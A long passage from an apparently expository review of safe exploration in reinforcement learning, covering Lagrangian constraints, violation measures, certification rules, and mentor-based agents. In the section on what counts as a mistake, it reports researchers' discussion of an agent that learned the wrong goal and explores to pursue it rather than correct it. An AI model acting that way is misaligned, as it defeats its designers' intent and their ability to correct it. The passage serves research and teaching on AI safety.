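Later work has tried to damp the oscillations. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, start with a limit on unsafe behavior close to the untrained agent's level and tighten it smoothly to the real limit. Their penalty also includes a running estimate of how that level drifts as the policy changes. In their experiments, the method lowered the rate of violations during training by up to 74% and their size by up to 89%.

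Such methods still need careful tuning. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) reports 2,480 training runs on eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym. It compares the plain update of the fine with one that also reacts to the current excess, and neither was better on every task. On a navigation task with a budget of 10, the plain update stayed within the budget, with an average cost of 9.1 and a return of 6.6, while the more responsive one finished with a cost of 27.5 and a return of 22.3. On a button-pressing task with a budget of 25, the plain update went over the budget with a cost of 26.7, while the other stayed within it at 24.9.

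Two methods can also exceed a safety budget by the same average amount but fail in different ways. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares its method, Safe AD, with a Lagrangian baseline on a simulated four-legged robot. The baseline went over budget in 18% of episodes, by about 12 on average, while Safe AD went over in 36%, by about 6. Averaged over all episodes, the excess was about 2.2 for both. Someone who can repair small damage but not large damage would prefer Safe AD.

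How the violations are totalled matters even more. Suppose ten episodes have a cost of 50 each, the next ten have a cost of zero, and the budget is 25 per episode. Adding up the differences from the budget gives zero, as if nothing had gone wrong. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025) uses a stricter measure that counts only the excesses. This gives 250, and later episodes under budget cannot reduce it. By this measure, the car's total in the worked example keeps growing by 15 every four rounds.

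*Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) introduces FlexDOME, an algorithm whose strict total of safety violations, in which safe episodes don't offset unsafe ones, hardly grows as training continues. FlexDOME starts with a tighter limit than the real one and relaxes it as data arrive. Among comparable earlier methods, in which the agent's latest policy becomes good and not just the average of its policies, the best bound on this total grew as T^(6/7) over T episodes. Going from a thousand episodes to a million would multiply that bound by about 370. FlexDOME's greater safety comes with slower learning. Its bound on regret grows as T^(5/6), or about 320-fold over the same range, while the bounds for some methods without its guarantees grow only 32-fold.

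FlexDOME's schedule is the reverse of the one Zhang and colleagues use. Theirs is lenient early on so that the fine does not overshoot, while FlexDOME's is strict early on because the agent has learned the least then. Starting strict makes more sense if the concern is harm during learning, although the FlexDOME experiments cover only small problems with a limited number of states. FlexDOME also requires that at least one policy meet the limit with room to spare. The policy itself need not be known, but the amount of room must be known in advance because the algorithm uses it as an input.

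A budget for a whole episode can still allow a dangerous step if the other steps are harmless. Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, limit the average cost of each decision and add up every excess. Their agent doesn't need to know a safe policy in advance, but one must exist. The total excess grows at most roughly as the square root of the number of episodes, and far more slowly if every action that exceeds the limit does so by a clear margin.

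An action just above the limit is hard to tell from one just below it. As a rule of thumb, telling apart two averages that differ by m takes about 1/m² trials. If an action exceeds the limit by a margin of 0.1, detecting this takes about 100 trials, for a total excess of 10. With a margin of 0.01, it takes about 10,000 trials and the total excess is 100, so barely unsafe actions can do the most damage in total.

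Another possibility is to confine violations to a first phase, as *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does. The agent uses that phase to estimate what it needs to know, and with high probability, every policy it follows afterward stays within the limit.

### Finding every unsafe option in finite time

Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) prove in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* that an agent can stop doing harm altogether after a finite number of trials. Their simplest case is a bandit problem, in which the agent faces the same choice repeatedly and nothing else changes. The choice is like picking from a row of slot machines, each with its own unknown probability of causing damage when pulled. In the strict version, a machine is unsafe if it can ever cause damage.

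The method is to discard a machine the first time it causes damage. The agent never discards a safe machine this way, because a safe machine never causes any. If an unsafe machine causes damage with probability p, the agent needs 1/p pulls on average to catch it. Castellano and colleagues call the number of pulls of unsafe machines the exposure, whether or not a pull does damage. With three unsafe machines whose probabilities are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01, the expected exposure is at most

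2 + 10 + 100 = 112 pulls

Each of the three unsafe machines does damage only once. Most of the exposure comes from the machine least likely to do harm on any one pull.

Finding the machine that pays best is harder than identifying the unsafe ones. The agent has to compare averages, and it must keep checking machines that look worse in case it was unlucky with them, so its regret grows without limit. For safety in the strict sense, one instance of damage is enough to show that a machine is unsafe.

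Bounding the search time requires two assumptions. The agent must keep trying every machine it has not discarded, for example by choosing among them at random, and every unsafe machine must cause damage with at least some minimum probability each time it is tried. Suppose three of ten machines are unsafe, the agent chooses at random each round, and the minimum probability is 0.01. The agent then finds all three within about 1,270 rounds on average. If the minimum is 0.001, the bound is ten times as large.

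An agent that does not know the minimum will eventually find every unsafe machine, but can't tell when it has found them all. A machine that has done no harm in a thousand pulls might be safe, or it might cause damage once in a million pulls. So guaranteeing that the agent will eventually stop doing harm takes less outside knowledge than guaranteeing that it has already stopped.

Suppose the designer allows each machine to cause damage up to 10% of the time. A single instance of damage is then weak evidence that a machine exceeds this limit, so the agent keeps a score for each machine, based on how much better a 10% damage rate explains the results than a lower rate, such as 5%. Each instance of damage adds 0.69 to the score, and each harmless pull subtracts 0.05. The agent discards a machine when its score reaches 3. This keeps the chance of wrongly discarding a machine with a damage rate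 of 5% or less to at most one in twenty.

With these settings, an unsafe machine survives at most about 146 pulls on average. There are two ways to catch it sooner:

- The agent can accept more mistakes. If it may wrongly discard a fifth of the clearly safe machines, the bound falls to about 79 pulls.
- It can compare 10% with a lower rate. If the lower rate is 1%, the bound falls to about 22 pulls, but a machine anywhere between 1% and 10% loses its protection against being discarded.

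Either way, the agent reduces its exposure by discarding some safe machines, possibly including the one with the highest reward. Castellano and colleagues saw this in a simulation with 1,000 machines, where the agent discarded the largest number of safe machines under the settings that gave the lowest exposure.

The strict version also extends to problems with changing states. In these problems, an action can be unsafe because it leads to a state from which damage is unavoidable, even if the damage comes several steps later. The agent marks an action as unsafe if the action causes damage or leads to a state where every action is already marked. The expected number of trials is again finite, though it grows with the number of states and actions, the delay before damage shows, and how rare the rarest transitions are.

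The proof assumes that the agent can sample any action in any state at any time. With a physical robot, someone would have to pick it up after each crash and put it wherever the algorithm required. In a simulated room five metres square with an obstacle in the middle, the robot learned which moves were unsafe over two million episodes, each ending early if it hit something. A learner that then used this knowledge reached its goal safely in all 100 test runs, whereas an ordinary learner did so in 49 after 50,000 episodes of training. Two million episodes is a reasonable number in a simulator but far too many for a real robot.

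### When the first violation is fatal

Keeping the number of accidents finite does not help if the first one is fatal, and a budget on average cost can still allow a fatal accident. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) object to budgets for this reason in *SB-TRPO*. They think budgets suit soft costs such as wear or battery use, but that no amount of catastrophic failure is meaningfully "acceptable".

Giving the catastrophe a large cost does not solve this. If a scrape costs 1 and a death costs 1,000, a budget of 25 still permits a 2.5% chance of death in every episode. The Lagrangian penalty also adjusts only after costs have occurred. In the Safety Gym experiments, each update for the Point and Car robots used 30 episodes of data. If a policy killed someone once in 10,000 episodes, 99.7% of these batches would contain no death, and the penalty would not increase in response to the danger. Achiam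 concedes that oscillations make the standard Lagrangian method unsuitable where a catastrophe must not happen even once.

Wagner and colleagues respond by setting the budget to zero. Each update of their method must achieve a fixed share of the largest cost reduction available, and can otherwise improve the reward. But they assume that training happens in a simulator or another controlled setting, and say that safe exploration is beyond their scope. Their method therefore makes the final policy safer without making the learning safer. Liaw and Plaut observe that a budget at or near zero does account for irreparable errors, but that the agent must then still learn which actions are catastrophic without trying them.

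Castellano and colleagues partly address this by including the agent's remaining allowance of damage in its state, so that a limit of, say, three accidents holds on every run and not just on average. The method doesn't help if the first accident is fatal, and the agent still learns which actions are unsafe by having accidents.

A more useful reply is to count near misses against the budget. The danger areas in Safety Gym work this way, since entering one counts against the robot's budget but does it no physical harm. If coming within a metre of a pedestrian counts against a self-driving car's budget, the car can exceed that budget many times and learn from it before anyone gets hurt. This works only if the designer knows what usually comes before a disaster and the margin is wide enough for the agent to learn within it. When disasters come without warning, a budget gives no protection against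 the first one.

### What counts as a mistake

Soon after Safety Gym appeared, several AI safety researchers disagreed about what such work measures. Evan Hubinger argued that avoiding "accidental mistakes" is a poor description of it, because an accident could be a failure that either the engineer or the trained system did not intend. Failures the engineer did not intend cover most of AI safety. Failures the system did not intend are a narrower category, and one that assumes the system is coherent enough to intend anything. Hubinger considered reducing these a capability problem rather than a safety problem, because a system that makes fewer mistakes by its own standards is simply more capable.

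Hubinger proposed distinguishing two kinds of exploration instead. In within-episode exploration, a policy gathers information to use in the same episode. Rohin Shah's example was OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2 and would check how much health a powerful monster had in the current game. Ordinary training encourages this because the information helps the system win. Across-episode exploration gathers data that will improve the policy in later episodes, and it can lower the reward in the current one. Designers have to add it on purpose, for example by making some actions random. Hubinger thought that safe exploration research is really about making this second kind less harmful. This matters most when the agent learns in the real world, where it might crash a real car to get more data about crashes.

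He also wanted to know what exploration teaches an agent about its goal. Suppose an agent has learned to head for a green arrow in mazes, although its designers wanted it to reach the end. In a larger maze, it will explore to find the arrow. It has no reason to try both the arrow and the end to see which one its designers meant. More exploration of this kind makes the agent better at pursuing the wrong goal.

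Shah replied that machine learning researchers already use "safe exploration" to mean avoiding accidental mistakes during exploration, and that a second meaning would cause confusion. He agreed that the definition makes little sense for very powerful systems, because it is written from the viewpoint of an engineer outside the system, but he found it reasonable for current ones. An engineer who wants to train a self-driving car without a single collision has a clear problem and can use what engineers know about driving to solve it. He also pointed out that Safety Gym counts violations over all of training, so it does measure exploration across episodes.

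The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since both describe the same experiments and neither denies that harm during training matters. Hubinger's question about goals is separate, and measuring the cost rate can't answer it, because an agent could finish training without a single violation and still have learned to seek the arrow rather than the maze's exit.

Alex Ray, the first author of the Safety Gym paper, doubted that the distinction would last. People learn without episodes, and he expected, though not strongly, that episode boundaries would become obsolete for machines too. Hubinger largely agreed, but worried that an agent with its own goal would then explore only to pursue that goal better, not to correct it. Another reply was that one could still ask whether training rewards a given piece of exploration, with or without episodes. Ray also expected the line between accidents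 and other unwanted behaviour to blur. For example, engineers want a robot arm to avoid crashing into a table, which is an accident, but they would also like it to avoid movements that wear it out.

Ray's priority was for agents to learn about safety from few samples. He repeated a joke that current methods learn not to run into a wall by running into it millions of times. He thought that, for now, anything that makes learning more efficient probably makes exploration safer too, but that designers might later have to let agents learn other skills more slowly so that they learn about safety faster.

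Another participant suggested dropping the separate definition. If we treat all the episodes as a single long decision problem and require low regret, safety follows whenever catastrophes are bad enough. Suppose the agent can gain 1 point per episode by exploring, over 1,000 episodes, and loses 10,000 points if it crashes. A single crash outweighs the 1,000 points it could gain, so an agent with low regret has to avoid crashing while still learning what it can.

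This definition gives rare disasters due weight, which a cost rate does not. But it doesn't make low regret any easier to achieve, since no agent can guarantee low regret in the two-world problem without outside help. If even one crash is unacceptable, the agent has to recognise dangerous actions from what it has learned by taking safe ones.

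## The case for inferring safety from a known safe start

With a known safe start and a limit on how fast safety changes, an agent can judge the safety of states it has never visited. Suppose a rover is on a 10-degree slope, and the steepness of the ground never changes by more than 2 degrees per metre. The rover then knows, before it moves, that the slope one metre ahead is at most 12 degrees. On this view, the agent can work outwards from its safe start and find the danger without taking an unsafe action.

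### The certification rule

The states that the agent has inferred to be safe make up its certified safe set, which some papers call the pessimistic safe set. A new state s can join if the set already contains a state s′ with

l(s′) − L × d(s, s′) ≥ h

Here l(s′) is a lower confidence bound, the lowest value that the safety of s′ is likely to have given the measurements so far, d(s, s′) is the distance between the two states, L is the Lipschitz constant and h is the safety threshold. The agent certifies s as safe if the lower bound at s′, minus the most that safety could drop between s′ and s, is at least h.

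Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, use this rule for a simulated rover on Martian terrain. They define the safety of a grid cell as minus the tangent of its slope, so steeper cells have lower values. Their limit is 29 degrees, which makes h about −0.554, and they set L to 0.08 per cell. Suppose the lower bound at one certified cell is −0.30, a slope of about 17 degrees. The table gives the worst values nearby cells could have with L at 0.08 and at three times that.

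| Distance in cells | Worst value, L = 0.08 | Worst value, L = 0.24 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.38 | −0.54 |
| 2 | −0.46 | −0.78 |
| 3 | −0.54 | −1.02 |
| 4 | −0.62 | −1.26 |

The rover can certify cells up to three cells away with L at 0.08, but only the nearest ones with L at 0.24.

The rover can then drive to a newly certified cell and measure the ground there. If the lower bound at that cell is also −0.30, certification reaches another three cells. If it is −0.50, certification stops there, because the next cell could be as low as −0.58.

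### Where the lower bound comes from

Sensors are noisy, so the agent needs a way to turn measurements into bounds. Most work on this rule uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a function at every point and gives the uncertainty of each prediction. The designer chooses a kernel, a formula for how closely the values at two states are related. Nearby states usually have closely related values, so a measurement at one state also reduces the uncertainty at the states near it.

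For example, let the kernel for two cells at distance d be k = exp(−d²/8), and scale the safety values so that the standard deviation before any data is 1. After one measurement with a noise variance of 0.01, the remaining variance at distance d is

σ² = 1 − k²/1.01

The standard deviation σ is then about 0.10 at the measured cell, 0.48 one cell away and 0.99 four cells away. The measurement gives precise information about its own cell, some about the neighbours and almost none about distant cells.

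The confidence interval at each state is μ ± βσ, where μ is the predicted value and β is a multiplier. β must be large enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the intervals contain the true values at all states and times. As new data arrive, the agent keeps the tightest bounds so far, so a certified state never loses its certification.

Gaussian processes become slow as data accumulate because their computation grows with the cube of the number of measurements. Murali and colleagues instead use a weighted average of the measurements taken within a fixed distance λ. Noise causes part of the error in this average, and that part shrinks with more data. The rest arises because the measured cells may differ from the cell being estimated. This part can be as large as L × λ, and more data do not reduce it. With L at 0.08 and λ at one cell, the lower bound is always at least 0.08 below the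 estimate, which reduces the rover's reach by one cell.

### Getting there and back

A rover that respects only the slope limit can get stuck in a crater, so Turchetta and colleagues also require a safe path from each new state back to the certified set (returnability). The agent must also be able to enter that state from the set in one step (reachability).

To check returnability, the agent starts with the states it has already certified. It adds every state that meets the threshold and has an action leading into this group, and repeats this until it finds no more. The states left out are those with no safe way back to the certified ones.

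The agent also has to decide where to measure next. In Turchetta and colleagues' method, it looks for expanders, which are certified states where a favourable measurement would let it certify another state. It chooses the most uncertain expander and takes the shortest safe path there. It stops when no expanders remain or when their uncertainty falls below a set tolerance.

Murali and colleagues give a short proof that this keeps the agent safe. Assume that every true safety value lies inside its confidence interval.

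1. The starting states are safe by assumption.
2. Suppose every state certified so far is safe. A new state s can join only if some certified state s′ satisfies l(s′) − L × d(s, s′) ≥ h.
3. The true safety of s′ is at least l(s′), and safety can drop by at most L × d(s, s′) between s′ and s. Therefore g(s) ≥ g(s′) − L × d(s, s′) ≥ l(s′) − L × d(s, s′) ≥ h.
4. So s is safe too. The agent enters only certified states, so every state it visits is safe.

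The proof can fail only if some interval does not contain the true value, and the chance of that is at most δ over the whole run, however long it lasts. Murali and colleagues get this bound by dividing δ among all the intervals. If δ is 0.05 and each of 1,600 cells has one interval for reward and another for safety, each interval can have at most about a 0.0016% chance of missing the true value.

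The proof also assumes that the agent knows where each action leads. A rover whose wheels slip could end up in a cell it had not certified as safe.

### From keeping a way back to certifying states

Moldovan and Abbeel did not make that assumption. It is uncertain which moves will work for their rover, which must keep a high enough probability of getting home. They proved that deciding whether any policy meets this requirement is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly.

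The proof turns a standard logic problem called 3SAT into a map. In effect, the road home crosses a series of rivers, each with three bridges. Hidden switches control the bridges, and one switch can open some while closing others. The rover has to work out whether any setting of the switches would let it get home. With 50 switches, there are about a million billion settings.

Moldovan and Abbeel solve an easier problem with a stricter safety requirement. They replace the possible maps with a single map on which each move succeeds with its average probability, and subtract a penalty for each uncertain move. In their terrain experiments, the penalty for a move that succeeds with probability p is 2p(1 − p), which is zero if the outcome is certain and 0.5 if the odds are even. The algorithm first finds the best way home from every state, then looks for the most informative outward policy that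 meets the safety requirement.

The penalty matters because the average map can overstate the rover's chance of getting home. If a slope has a 50% chance of being too steep, either every attempt to climb it will succeed or every attempt will fail. The average map treats each attempt as having a separate 50% chance of success, so the rover appears able to get home by trying repeatedly. When Moldovan and Abbeel used the average map without the penalty, the rover explored as poorly as one with no safety constraint, even with the required chance of return set at 98%.

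With the penalty, the method never overstates the rover's chance of getting home, but it can understate that chance. In one small grid, a move had a 20% chance of leaving the rover stuck, and the method calculated it as 40%. The method would therefore reject some moves that meet the designer's real requirement.

The certification rule comes from a simpler problem. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, an algorithm that looks for the best setting of a device or treatment without trying any setting whose result falls below a threshold. One application was therapeutic stimulation of the spinal cord. The problem is simpler because SafeOpt can move to any other certified setting after each trial, so it does not need a way back. It tries the most uncertain of the settings that might be the best or might enlarge the certified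 set.

Turchetta and colleagues combined SafeOpt's rule with the idea of keeping a way back. They assume that the agent knows where its moves lead, so finding a safe return path is an ordinary route-finding problem with no NP-hard part. In later two-phase methods, the agent uses the same approach to map the safe region before it pursues reward.

The assumption also avoids a difficulty that Moldovan and Abbeel had raised, which is that a list of safe states cannot express a risk that depends on how often the agent visits a state. In their example, a safe policy and an unsafe one use the same action in the same state. Similarly, if each crossing of a bridge has a small chance of breaking it, a thousand crossings may be unacceptable even if one is fine.

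### How far such exploration can get

Turchetta and colleagues also define the largest set of states that any algorithm could certify from a given start without visiting an unsafe state. It contains every state an agent would certify if it measured each certified state perfectly, applied the rule and the two travel conditions, and repeated this until nothing new qualified. Their algorithm eventually certifies every state this procedure would reach with a small measurement error, and certifies only states it would reach with perfect measurements. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) proves a similar limit for a version of SafeOpt with several safety constraints.

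This limit leaves out some safe states. In the rover example with L at 0.08, a cell must have a value of at least −0.474, which means a slope of at most about 25 degrees, before the rover can certify even the nearest neighbouring cell. If the rover comes to a wide hillside with a steady slope of 27 degrees, it can certify only a narrow strip along the edge, although the whole hillside is within the 29-degree limit. It will never try the rest, even with perfect sensors and unlimited time. If L is 0.24, the rover can't certify any neighbours from cells steeper than about 17 degrees.

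An unsafe gap can cut off safe ground. If L is correct, the area that the rule certifies around any measured cell contains no unsafe cells, so it ends before the gap. A rover on one side of a ravine could never certify the plain on the other side. Yang and colleagues likewise expect exploration with their own method to fill only the connected safe region that contains the start, unless someone restarts the agent in another region.

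The analysis covers agents that know which states are forbidden but not exactly where their actions lead. Each agent starts with an uncertain model, which lists the possible next states for each action in each state. The feasible zone contains the state-action pairs from which the agent can stay safe whichever of these possibilities is true.

The agent explores the whole zone and learns what happens there. It uses a Lipschitz limit on the environment's behaviour to rule out some possibilities outside the zone. This improves its model of the environment, which allows a larger zone that provides more data. The process ends at what Yang and colleagues call an equilibrium, where the zone is the largest the model allows and the model is the best that data from the zone can provide. They prove that the zone cannot grow unless data from inside it reduce the uncertainty outside, which requires some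 form of continuity.

In one experiment, the agent controls an object's position and speed and has to keep both within bounds. The true Lipschitz constant is 1.73. When the agent used this value, it found all of the largest possible feasible zone. With 1.90, an overestimate of 10%, it explored more slowly but still found the whole zone. With 2.00, an overestimate of 16%, it found only 1.08% of the zone.

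The size of the safe start mattered just as much. The agent began with an accurate model of its environment near the resting point. When the model covered states within a radius of 2, the agent found the whole zone, but with a radius of 1 it found 0.44% of it. These figures come from one small simulated task, and the threshold would be different elsewhere. They suggest that an agent can fail to explore because of a small error in the information its designer gave it.

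The assumption that nearby states are similarly safe can also be wrong, as Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023) point out in *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent can instead see which states within a few steps are unsafe, as a robot might with a camera. It learns where its actions lead by counting their results, and uses those counts to estimate the chance of entering an unsafe state soon. It also tracks how uncertain each estimate is, so it can avoid an action that looks safe only because the agent has little data on it. This works even where safety changes abruptly, such as at the edge of a cliff, but only for dangers that the sensor can detect.

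### Constants that nobody has measured

The safety proof assumes that L is known. Murali and colleagues chose 0.08 for an artificial grid, then used the same value for the Martian terrain without reporting that they had checked it there. If the true value were 0.24, the cell three steps away in the worked example could have a slope of 46 degrees, yet the rover would have certified it as safe.

Methods based on Gaussian processes need a second constant, an upper bound on the norm of the safety function, which the designer uses to choose the multiplier β. The norm measures how sharply the function varies relative to the kernel. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) reviews the known ways of expressing this norm and finds none that would let an engineer calculate a bound from realistic knowledge of a machine.

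They report that, as far as they know, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants had instead set β by a rule of thumb, commonly to 2, 3 or 4. Turchetta and colleagues used 2, so their theorem does not cover their rover experiment.

Fiedler and colleagues then tested how much this matters. They ran each version of SafeOpt 10,000 times on each of 100 randomly generated functions with a norm of 10, always with a valid Lipschitz constant. The table also includes their own algorithm, LoSBO. Performance is the final result as a share of the best possible result, with both measured from the safety threshold.

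| Method | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Runs that never started exploring | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, assumed norm 2.5 | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, correct norm 10 | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, assumed norm 20 | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0% | 0% | 0.02% | 90.90% |

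The chance of a violation was meant to be at most 1%. With an assumed norm of 2.5, the average violation rate across functions was within this limit, but the guarantee is meant to hold for each function, and on the worst one 1,338 of the 10,000 runs were unsafe. A designer can't just assume a very large norm to be careful, because at twice the correct value more than two thirds of the runs never started exploring. Even the correct value prevented exploration in about 30% of runs.

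LoSBO takes the Gaussian process out of the safety check. It certifies a state s from a single measurement y at s′ if

y − E − L × d(s, s′) ≥ h

where E is the largest possible measurement error. If the rover measures −0.28 and E is 0.02, the starting value is −0.30, as before, and certification again reaches three cells. The Gaussian process now only helps the agent choose where to measure, so a poor choice of β can slow exploration but cannot make it unsafe. If L and E are correct, the guarantee holds with certainty and not just with high probability. Fiedler and colleagues do not prove that LoSBO explores everything it could, and they suspect that it would explore badly in some unusual cases.

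LoSBO still needs L, which Fiedler and colleagues argue is easier to justify than the norm because engineers often know how sensitive a system is to changes in its settings. That seems right for a machine with well-understood physics, but less so for unfamiliar terrain. In their experiments, they calculated L from the test function itself and added 10%, which is impossible when the function is unknown. The agent also cannot safely estimate L by exploring because, as they point out, every measurement used for the estimate already has to be safe.

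Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) reply in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* that L is about as hard to estimate as the norm. They keep the norm and estimate it from data during exploration. At each step, their algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that fit the measurements so far and calculates the norm of each. It can discard nearly 80 of the largest norms and uses the largest remaining one as its bound. As measurements accumulate, the random functions become more like the true one and the bound tightens.

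In a test on 200 functions with known norms, the estimated norm was too low twice. The algorithm never broke the safety limit on six simulated control tasks, including a lunar lander in wind, or in 30 trials with a real pendulum. On the simulated tasks, SafeOpt often broke the limit when its assumed norm was small, and mostly explored little or stopped early when the assumed norm was large.

The formal guarantee is weaker than these results. With the settings used in the experiments, the theorem guarantees with 99% confidence that a run has a probability of at least 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%, of having no violations. A designer could require a higher probability, but the algorithm would then explore more cautiously.

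Tokmak and colleagues also estimate separate norms for small regions, because they expect the function to vary most sharply where it is unsafe. Their example is a system that multiplies its distance from a target by a constant a at each step. If a is 0.9999, the distance shrinks towards zero. If a is 1.0001, it grows about 22,000-fold over 100,000 steps. A tiny change in a setting therefore makes a huge difference at the boundary of safety. A single norm large enough to cover this boundary would make the agent far too cautious everywhere else, while one estimated from the safe side might barely reflect the sharp change.

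The theorem also makes a new assumption, that the true function comes from the same probability distribution as the random ones. Tokmak and colleagues concede that nobody can sample from nature's distribution, and that their method therefore imposes prior beliefs about the function. The designer no longer has to guess the norm, but must instead guess what kind of function the agent will meet. If the real terrain contains a cliff unlike anything in the 1,000 random functions, measurements from the flat ground in front of it may not reveal the mistake.

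## The case for relying on people who know the danger

A designer who has to guess what terrain an agent will meet may know someone who has driven on it for years. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, argues that if a person can do a task, the knowledge needed to avoid its traps already exists, and the difficulty is getting it into the algorithm. Much of this knowledge is intuitive and hard to turn into a formula, so it may be easier to keep the person involved while the agent learns, so that the agent can ask for help or the person can step in.

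### Leaving exploration to a mentor

After proving that an agent that tries everything will destroy itself or become unable to, Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that leaves exploration to a mentor. Mentee has two sets of beliefs. One assigns a probability to every computable environment, and Mentee updates it after each step. The other assigns a probability to each policy the mentor might have, and Mentee updates it only when the mentor acts. Each step then goes as follows:

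1. Mentee calculates how much it would expect to learn if the mentor took over for one step, two steps, and so on.
2. It turns these amounts into a probability of deferring.
3. With that probability, the mentor chooses the action. Otherwise, Mentee takes the action with the highest expected long-run reward under its own beliefs.

The amount learned is the information gain, which measures how far Mentee's beliefs would move. One-step runs contribute this much to the probability of deferring:

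½ × min(1, η × expected information gain)

The designer chooses η. If η is 0.1, an expected gain of 2 bits contributes 0.1, and an expected gain of 0.02 bits contributes 0.001. Longer runs contribute according to their gain per step, with a weight of 1/6 for two steps, 1/12 for three, and so on. Mentee also counts runs that it could have started a few steps earlier, which gives the mentor a chance to finish them.

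Cohen and colleagues prove two results that hold with probability 1, assuming that the mentor's true policy is among Mentee's candidates and that rewards beyond a fixed horizon count for little.

- Mentee's probability of deferring tends to zero. Mentee starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, so it has only a finite amount to learn. If the probability kept rising above 1%, say, Mentee would go on learning forever.
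- In the long run, Mentee's policy is worth at least as much as the mentor's would be from the same position. When the mentor has almost nothing left to teach, Mentee can accurately predict what the mentor's policy would earn, and it switches if its own plan earns less.

A mentor can be useful without being good at the task. In the grid experiment with traps, the agent Mentee did best. It earned more reward than its mentor, which avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Mentee deferred to the mentor on an average of 6.7% of steps over 20 runs.

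The second guarantee is weaker than it sounds because, like asymptotic optimality, it covers the agent's performance only from its current state, even if the agent has already suffered a disaster it can't undo. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that only Mentee's exploration is safe, and that Mentee could still destroy itself while exploiting if its beliefs generalise badly.

In the two-world problem, for example, Mentee can try action B without asking the mentor if its prior makes B more likely to give a high reward than to be deadly. Seeing the mentor avoid B, even a thousand times, would not raise Mentee's estimate of the danger, because Mentee treats the mentor's policy and the environment as independent.

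### Checking what the advisor might do

Kosoy's agent learns about danger from what its advisor avoids. Each of its hypotheses describes both where actions lead and which actions the advisor might take in each state. There are finitely many hypotheses, states and actions. In every state, the advisor must never take an action that leads into a trap, and it must take one of the best long-run actions with a probability above some minimum ε.

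The agent uses a form of Thompson sampling to choose which hypothesis to plan with. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action in that state under every hypothesis it still considers possible. If so, the agent goes ahead. Otherwise, it delegates the choice to the advisor and observes what the advisor does.

Cohen and colleagues say this agent takes an action in a state only after seeing the mentor take it in that state, but Kosoy's rule is less strict. Suppose a rover has two hypotheses about dark ground. Either the ground is firm and the advisor sometimes drives over it, or the ground is soft and the advisor always goes around it. Once the advisor crosses one dark patch, the rover can rule out the second hypothesis and cross all the other dark patches by itself.

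In the two-world problem, the agent learns from seeing the advisor avoid B. In world one, where B is the best action, the advisor would take it with probability above ε. If ε is 0.1, the chance of an advisor in world one choosing A 50 times in a row is at most 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. An agent that began with even odds and saw those 50 choices would be almost certain that B is a trap, without having tried it.

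If the agent looks 10,000 times further ahead, Kosoy's bound on total regret grows 1,000-fold and the number of delegations grows about tenfold. Kosoy measures regret against the best policy followed from the start, so it includes the full loss from falling into a trap. The advisor can be mediocre. If every action is safe, an advisor that acts at random meets both conditions, and the agent still learns to do nearly as well as possible.

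The agent discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold, because a single far-fetched hypothesis could otherwise keep it delegating. This creates a small risk of discarding the true hypothesis, which is at most 1% with 11 hypotheses and a threshold of 0.001.

A greater difficulty is that someone has to write the list of hypotheses and include the true one. The regret bound also grows with the list's length, by a factor of roughly 1,000 when the list goes from 10 hypotheses to 1,000.

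### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

A car never meets exactly the same traffic twice, so an agent needs to judge whether a new situation is similar enough to an old one. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that receives an input each round and either acts or asks a mentor. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the agent's score is the product of these probabilities, so small risks compound. An agent that is 99.9% safe in each round has a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe for 1,000 rounds.

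The agent never sees these probabilities and learns only from the mentor's answers. It relies on local generalization, the assumption that the mentor's action for one input is almost as safe for a similar input. The difference in safety is at most L times the distance between the two inputs.

A mentor and local generalization are not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the agent asks the mentor in a shrinking share of rounds, then in the worst case it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. This is true even if the mentor is perfect and the agent knows L and all the inputs in advance.

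The proof divides the inputs, which are numbers from 0 to 1, into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky. The safe action varies between sections without any pattern, so an answer in one section gives no information about the next.

Suppose there are 10,000 sections, L is 1, and the agent handles a million inputs but asks the mentor only 1,000 times. It has to guess in at least 9,000 sections and guesses wrong in about half of them, so it takes about 450,000 wrong actions. Each wrong action has, on average, a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, so the agent has about a 0.001% chance of avoiding one, while the mentor is certain to avoid one.

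The agent can do much better if the mentor's behaviour follows a learnable pattern, such as braking whenever the car ahead is closer than some fixed distance. The mentor's answers then narrow down that distance, which helps the agent even on inputs far from those it asked about. More generally, Plaut and colleagues assume that the agent knows a class of policies containing the mentor's, and that an agent could learn this class if mistakes were harmless.

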